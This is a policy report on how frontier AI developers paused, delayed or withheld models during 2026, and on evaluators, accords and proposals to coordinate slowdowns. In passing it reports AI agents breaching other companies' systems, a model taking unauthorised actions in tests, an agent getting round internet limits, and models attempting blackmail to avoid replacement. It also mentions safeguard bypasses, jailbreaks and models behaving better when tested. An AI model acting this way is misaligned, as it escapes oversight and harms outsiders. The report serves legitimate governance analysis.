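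Anthropic has ruled out agreements that would silence safety concerns. It also lets staff report suspected breaches of its safety policy to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and has promised to protect them from retaliation. The board receives a summary every three months and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. The policy does not guarantee the trust the same information, even though the trust may have to decide whether directors are doing their job.

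California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. It also protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Other employees have weaker protection under this law, even if they are the first to notice a problem.

Owning shares can discourage employees from opposing the company's leaders. Someone with $3 million in shares loses $300,000 on paper if a delayed launch pushes the price down by 10 per cent. But once a company is listed, employees can sell their shares when trading rules permit, then resign without giving up most of their savings. Anthropic's listing may therefore make it easier for some employees to leave in protest, but more expensive for others to argue for delay.

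Anthropic has also given employees Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters but no right to profits. These could give staff a small formal role in protecting the company's mission. But if employees' votes helped the founders overrule the trust, they would remove a check on management. The open letter of July 2026 shows that many employees favour companies slowing down together, but not that they would vote to delay their own company alone.

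### Has anyone stopped a model?

No board, trust, committee or parent company is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model against management's wishes. OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive, but not to block a release. Amodei himself initiated Anthropic's training delay in November 2026, and there is no public sign that the trust demanded it.

Some influence on a company's leaders would not be visible from outside. An executive might abandon a launch because he expected the trustees to object, or a director might privately persuade him to wait two weeks. Companies have little reason to publish such disagreements, and the people involved usually have duties of confidentiality. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have delayed a model without anyone outside the company knowing. A director or an embedded evaluator could confirm such a delay, but none has done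 so publicly.

OpenAI gave up its attempt to end its nonprofit's control after talking to the attorneys general, which is the clearest case of outsiders changing a plan at one of these companies. The attorneys general could sue OpenAI and held no shares that would lose value if they did. They also did not have to keep OpenAI's employees from leaving, the problem that had defeated its board in 2023.

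## Decisions to pause, delay or withhold a model

No board or trust is known to have stopped a frontier model, so most of the restraint developers showed in 2026 came from their managers. Some of the rest came from the US government, which asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners and in June forced Anthropic to withdraw a model the company wanted to keep selling.

The table lists the main decisions by the date they took effect or became public. The last column shows whether the developer's safety framework required the decision.

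| Date | What the company held back | Trigger | What continued | Length | Stated or visible cost | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Tests of its hacking ability | Use by about 50 organisations | February to June | Part of a lead of several months | No |
| 12 June | Anthropic: Fable 5, already on sale | US government order | Other Claude models | Past 15 June | No public figure | No |
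| 14 August | Anthropic: release of "Model 2" | Unclear | Development in general | No release planned | No public figure | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Its agents' breach of other companies | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Computing power for extra monitoring | Arguably |
| 31 August | Anthropic: some cyber tests and riskier training | Its models' unauthorised actions | Other training | Several weeks | 150 engineers moved, new features paused | No |
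| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Tests of its hacking ability | Sale of a restricted version | Open-ended | No public figure | Yes |
| 15 September | Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | No public figure | Unclear |
| 25 September | OpenAI: other training and tool use by its strongest models | An agent got round internet limits | Unclear | Less than eight weeks for at least some work | No public figure | Unclear |
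| 28 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Work on a successor | Successor released 17 November | No public figure | Unclear |
| 30 September | Google: wide release of Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Restricted access | Unclear | No public figure | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic: its next pre-training run | Expected risks | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | "Very substantial" | No |
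| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some models, full internal use of one | Weak monitoring and detection of misuse | Sale of existing models | No end date | "Costly delays" | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic: research on better models, using each new frontier model | Expected self-improvement | Safety and security research | 14 days per model | No public figure | No |

Only three of the 13 decisions clearly followed a security incident. Six were based on the company's forecast of risk, drawn from tests or from what it expected of its next models. One followed a government order, and the reasons for the other three are unclear. But until Anthropic postponed its pre-training run, every known halt to training came after something had gone wrong. Before then, forecasts had only led companies to hold back products, which weakens their competitive position less than halting training does.

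### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that selling it to anyone would have given attackers ways into nearly all the software on Earth. Anthropic instead gave it to companies that could repair widely used programs, through Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations had access, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, and Anthropic donated $100 million in usage credits for the model.

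Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. But thezvi points out that Anthropic had published examples of the flaws, and that some of the largest technology and security companies had joined the scheme. Those companies would probably have noticed if Anthropic had been bluffing.

In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available about four months later, in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he added in the post, which is quoted in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Four months probably overstates the sacrifice, since Anthropic would have spent some of that time on testing anyway. The model was also very expensive to run, and AllMind lists a shortage of computing power among the reasons for limiting access. Because Anthropic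 couldn't have served every customer, it gave up less by limiting access.

Still, how the wait ended is consistent with a safety motive. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was now "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

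No written rule required Anthropic to wait. Its framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, and thezvi observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that since February the framework has not included a test that models must pass before release. The company's leaders were more careful than their policy required.

*Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026) uses press reports to reconstruct the dispute that ended with Anthropic withdrawing Fable 5 three days after its launch. Amazon's chief executive told the US government about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Officials reportedly pressed Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused, saying that it knew of the problem and that others had exaggerated it. The government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone.

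Outsiders can be surer in this case than in any other that the company would otherwise have decided differently, because the company said so at the time. The case is evidence of the power of governments rather than of self-governance, and it doesn't show that the government was right about the danger. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

In an August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but that it was not slowing development broadly (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

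Anthropic's staff can still use a model that the company hasn't released. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how an AI takeover might begin at this stage, with the model doing research by itself and helping to build a more capable successor.

### Training pauses after the breaches

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July led to the first big pause in training. According to Axios, Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to stop. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, smaller runs and tests were continuing, but its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August.

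The framework may have required some of this, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Altman gave a broader reason in a post quoted by SmarterX, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

Anthropic had its own incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also suspended some pre-release cyber tests. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), it wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it trains models. About 150 product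 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic had begun moving those engineers in April, before the incidents that made the work public.

Anthropic announced its pause only afterwards, at the end of August, and a rival can't respond to a pause it doesn't know about. In the models of pacing, a firm slows down because it sees its rival slowing down, but the two leading developers slowed down that summer for separate reasons.

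A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed both pauses and asked the companies to act next time before a loss of control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted pacing that was "predictable" and "verifiable", and told Nolan that the companies' decisions so far had been ad hoc.

OpenAI soon announced another pause. On 20 September, one of its agents got round limits on internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported. By 25 September, the company had said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 53 days later, so it must have restarted at least some of this work before then.

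Meanwhile, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's incidents. The model had been due in October and its successor arrived on 17 November, so the cancellation delayed an upgrade for customers by only two and a half to seven weeks.

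Much less is known about Meta and Google. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. About six weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access. A limited launch can be a precaution, but companies also limit launches when they are short of computing power.

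### Anthropic's November delay

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced several measures, and the press gave most attention to the postponed training run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American developers are so close together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic could wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

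Anthropic is using the delay to change how it works. Dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run models, have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic now requires restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

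Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the results "costly delays". Separately, Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one advanced model to test it further and improve monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Few outlets mentioned this internal delay, whose length is not public, but it may slow the company more than a late product would.

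The 14-day wait applies at the same point. During it, Anthropic's researchers may still use the model for safety and security work if the company has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait as long.

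In *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on Tech Trenches, a software developer doubts that outsiders can check any of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Capabilities and safety research often overlap, so a team that wanted to use a new model early could probably find a safety reason.

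Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October is better evidence for the delay than Amodei's word. In it, the company had told investors that it had put off pre-training a frontier model for more than a month. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay and accepts that some delay probably did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The prospectus and the essay give somewhat different reasons. In the prospectus, Anthropic was protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In the essay, Amodei gave better alignment as a further reason. Preventing theft makes the world safer if the thief would misuse the model, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset, so any developer about to spend heavily on a training run would have some interest in securing the result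 first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than a six-week delay.

### What rivals did in the meantime

No company is publicly known to have delayed a model because a rival had delayed one. OpenAI published its statement on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay but did not announce a matching delay in training.

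Several companies released models while a competitor was holding one back. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These launches kept competitive pressure on OpenAI, but the companies had probably planned them long before. There is no evidence that any company rushed a release to exploit a rival's pause.

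The Mythos case gives a rough idea of how long a company can keep a dangerous ability to itself. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Organisations in Project Glasswing thus had about six months after the April announcement to fix their programs before a competitor came close. If they used that time well, the delay did some good even though no other company followed Anthropic's example, but it did not keep the ability out of circulation permanently.

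### What holding back cost

Investors did not punish Anthropic for withholding its best model, Mythos, from general sale. The company's valuation more than doubled during that time, from $380 billion in a February funding round to $965 billion in another on 28 May, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Sales of its other models were growing quickly, so the rise shows only that the company could easily afford to wait, not that waiting cost it nothing.

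Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed during the summer months when the company paused some training and stopped work on new product features. The pauses may have contributed to the slowdown, though Mowshowitz mainly blames disappointing models, and no published figure separates the two effects. By mid-November Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' general index again, so its loss of rank did not last.

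The November delay cannot be measured yet, because it will show only when the next model is late. Six weeks of revenue at third-quarter rates is about $7.8 billion, but Anthropic still earns money from its existing models and loses only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought. If that model would have raised sales by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million.

The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. For a company worth around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $90 billion, over 100 times the cost in this example. The essay may have contributed little to the rise, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy it. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

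Some costs of caution are too small or scattered to appear in a company's accounts. Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it. This would be a direct commercial cost of a safeguard, but the claim is Amodei's own, and Constantin does not report how many customers left.

### Decisions to go ahead

Developers were less cautious during the year than a list of their pauses suggests. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The version on general sale refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI gave only a small group access to the model's full abilities. Three days later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".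 He hoped for more voluntary slowdowns, according to Outlook Business.

That weekend OpenAI also disclosed that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). The company was using AI to speed up its research while warning about fast AI progress. The launch went ahead despite Pachocki's warning, though his position is consistent if he thinks that one company's slowdown would achieve little.

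Anthropic similarly launched Claude Opus 5.5 soon after Amodei's September essay, and it released two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The models that bring in revenue came out roughly on time, while customers would not notice a postponed training run for months.

Google has shown even less visible restraint. In September it reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired, according to KTVU. That same month, Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google then launched its four Gemini 4 models.

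### Commitment, necessity or positioning

Amodei presents Anthropic's delays as the result of its commitment to safety. Semafor offers a commercial explanation for OpenAI's delays, summed up as "Safety is the product". On this view, a company can't expect businesses to trust its agents if they break into other people's systems, so it has to stop and repair them. Others think the companies want to look responsible before regulators act or investors buy shares.

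Necessity best explains the August and September training pauses. They ended within weeks, followed failures that had already harmed outsiders, and dealt with faults that could have led to lawsuits or lost customers. Necessity also best explains the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. OpenAI's leaders may also have been sincerely worried, but a purely commercial company would probably have done something similar, though perhaps more briefly.

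Critics who suspect that Anthropic's warnings are positioning rely mostly on their dates. Tech Trenches notes that the warnings this year have come close to product launches or fundraising, but concedes that nobody can prove the company timed them. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic has so many launches and financial events. It filed for its share sale confidentially on 1 June, launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, published its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed on 19 November. About half the days from June to November fall within 11 days of one of those events, so a warning issued on a random day in that period would have about an even chance of seeming well timed.

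The order of events in the autumn also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic invented the training delay to attract investors. Anthropic disclosed the delay before its shares began trading, in a list of risks where it warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and help competitors. A company that had invented the delay to attract investors would be unlikely to have introduced it that way. Once the shares were trading, however, Anthropic cited the same delay as evidence of its leadership.

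Investors may not have been the main audience by then. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and critics objected that it would override parts of California's safety law. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. The essay offered those critics stronger proposals for legislation as well as the delay. Anthropic could have chosen the delay for safety reasons and publicised it for reputational ones, and we can't distinguish these motives from the dates alone.

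A company's safety commitment explains the most about its decision when no accident or law forced that decision and customers were unlikely to reward it. Mythos meets the first condition, although the shortage of computing power may explain part of the wait. The delayed internal use of an advanced model and the 14-day rule meet both, since almost nobody outside Anthropic can see them. They also have the least public evidence behind them. An embedded evaluator could check the training dates and record which projects used a new model during its first 14 days.

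January will be a better test of the training delay. Anthropic has promised to wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, and by then it may face stronger models from OpenAI and Google. If it extended the delay while losing customers to them, it would be hard to attribute the decision to a recent accident or the share price. If it starts training on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it had set itself and whether anyone else confirmed that it had met it.

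## Agreements between rivals, and how they could be checked

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but neither did so because the other had promised to. An agreement could tie one developer's decision to pause to another's. The agreements developers have signed cover sharing knowledge and hiring auditors. Limits on speed, which would be a much bigger sacrifice for them, are still proposals.

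### Sharing knowledge

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models (such as a new jailbreak), attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

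Members give up little by taking part in the agreement. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a company that reports one can expect useful warnings in return. No publicly known term requires a member to delay releasing a model after a warning.

A company also can't share what it hasn't noticed. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Until then, OpenAI couldn't tell its rivals what its agents had done because it didn't know.

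In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave testers detailed help with making drugs and biological weapons and with planning terrorist attacks. In simulations, every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its human operator to avoid being replaced.

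OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with those instructions. Jailbreaks worked on the Claude models more often than on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors.

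Both companies published results favorable to their rival, which makes the exchange more believable. But the models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the outcome, and neither company is known to have delayed anything because of it. The exchange also shows that rivals can cooperate at this level during a commercial dispute. In late July, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but still allowed access for safety tests.

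### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
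2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore comply by paying a demanding auditor to attack its monitoring system for a month, or by paying a friendly one to read its policies.

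The Accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps losing the administration's goodwill. Developers have reason to want that goodwill, since officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three months earlier.

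Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines, which CNA lists. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee by the same date. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards they will audit against are due. They may help write those standards, which could improve them but would also mean that the auditors were partly checking their own work.

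It is too early for any audit results. The most visible activity connected with the Accord so far is at OpenAI. The company admitted four outside assessors in November and said their work supports its Accord commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had already promised on 12 September to admit evaluators, 17 days before he signed the Accord, so OpenAI might have done this anyway.

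### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final model shortly before release. The research company Apollo Research objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for three reasons. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company watches its models, which nobody can learn by testing only the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

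A pre-release test would not have covered one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to Anthropic. Huamani and Chan explain that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and calls this access the key to verifying any promise about pace. Altman replied "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, but only in general terms in the posts Berkowitz quotes.

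The promises led to hard bargaining. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a lot of control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. METR responded with public proposals for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more flexible over time. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

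Anthropic is planning three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier for now and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

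OpenAI announced its own programme, with four evaluators, on 16 November. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring again. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

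The table compares the two arrangements that have the most public detail. The METR terms come from CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Apollo terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
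| **Subject** | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |
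| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Right to complain** | METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions and limits affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was down for a weekend, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

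*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports critics' claims that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside teams that investigated the Hugging Face breach, until the company fired him and two others who worked on safety. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

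OpenAI's partners can speak freely only to approved staff and can't read office messages, so the critics are right that they don't have the employee-like access described in the pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to what Amodei promised, although METR's staff can't see how the models are built.

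At both companies, the firm being examined picks its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution has said such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies publish firm commitments. Evaluators can publish an alarming report, but they can't stop a training run. Even so, short-term profit doesn't fully explain why the companies admit them. Few customers were asking for it, and the companies' resistance suggests that they consider the loss of secrecy a real drawback.

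### Stopping together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the research organisation GovAI, designed an agreement on pace three years before the industry's leaders endorsed the idea. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
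4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Each resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes this an agreement between rivals. Under the pledge that Anthropic dropped in 2026, a company that found a danger in its own model would have stopped alone. Here its rivals stop too, so it loses less ground by reporting the danger. But the rivals have to halt work that may have passed every test, and a company that had fallen behind could report a doubtful failure to delay the leaders.

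Alaga and Schuett propose four ways to enforce the scheme and see legal and practical obstacles to each. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or all hire the same auditor. Governments could also require pauses by law. One practical obstacle is that the scheme needs tests that a model clearly passes or fails. This became clearer when Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge proved too ambiguous.

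In July 2026 employees of the leading companies asked for help building the tools a joint slowdown would need. More than 1,200 had signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, by 29 July, including Amodei, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan. The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of slowing down later, not a pause. The request doesn't require the companies to give anything up, which makes it easier for employees of rival companies to sign together. It was still unusual for a chief executive to sign a statement that the world has no means of slowing his industry down.

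### Amodei's two essays

When campaigners called for a slowdown in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. In his September essay, he compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from their failures. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

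He also thought time was short, because within six to twelve months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

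On 30 November he moved from a plan to an outline for legislation, based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The most specific part is the speed limit, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Because this rule limits an activity, a checker would only need to know when training ended and what the company used the model for afterwards, not how intelligent the model is.

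David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, often by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. On the night the September essay came out, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

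Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of the suspicion but thinks the danger of a race is real. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and he objects to the industry policing itself.

Kahn replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while its rules keep competitors out, so it matters which rule a company asks for. Compulsory audits favour large companies. An audit that cost $20 million would take about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but might ruin a start-up, unless the law exempted small developers. The waiting period favours smaller companies instead. It applies only to companies that train new frontier models, so smaller ones could catch up while the leaders waited.

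Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge, since it postponed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait without a law requiring it to. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between American companies would leave out the Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that this limits how much it can do. He wrote in September that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, which he puts at six to twelve months at most. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies' progress by a full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

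The actual loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn from. Nobody has measured either effect.

Amodei's longer-term answer is to bring China in. According to Huamani and Chan, he ranks possible agreements from the most feasible to the hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
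- tests of models before release, possibly under a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- a limit on the overall pace of development, or a pause.

He argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. Such a slowdown would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos, but a government would find it much harder to see what another country's researchers use a model for.

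Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" for now. China's reaction gives her view some support. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, the American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November, although a hotline only requires them to share information.

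Open models are a further problem, since no agreement can recall them once released. But a slowdown among the leading developers can still be useful if they reach each dangerous ability first. By restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave defenders about six months before an open Chinese model came close to matching it. An agreement that gave defenders a similar head start on every new danger would be worth having, even if developers outside it never slowed down.

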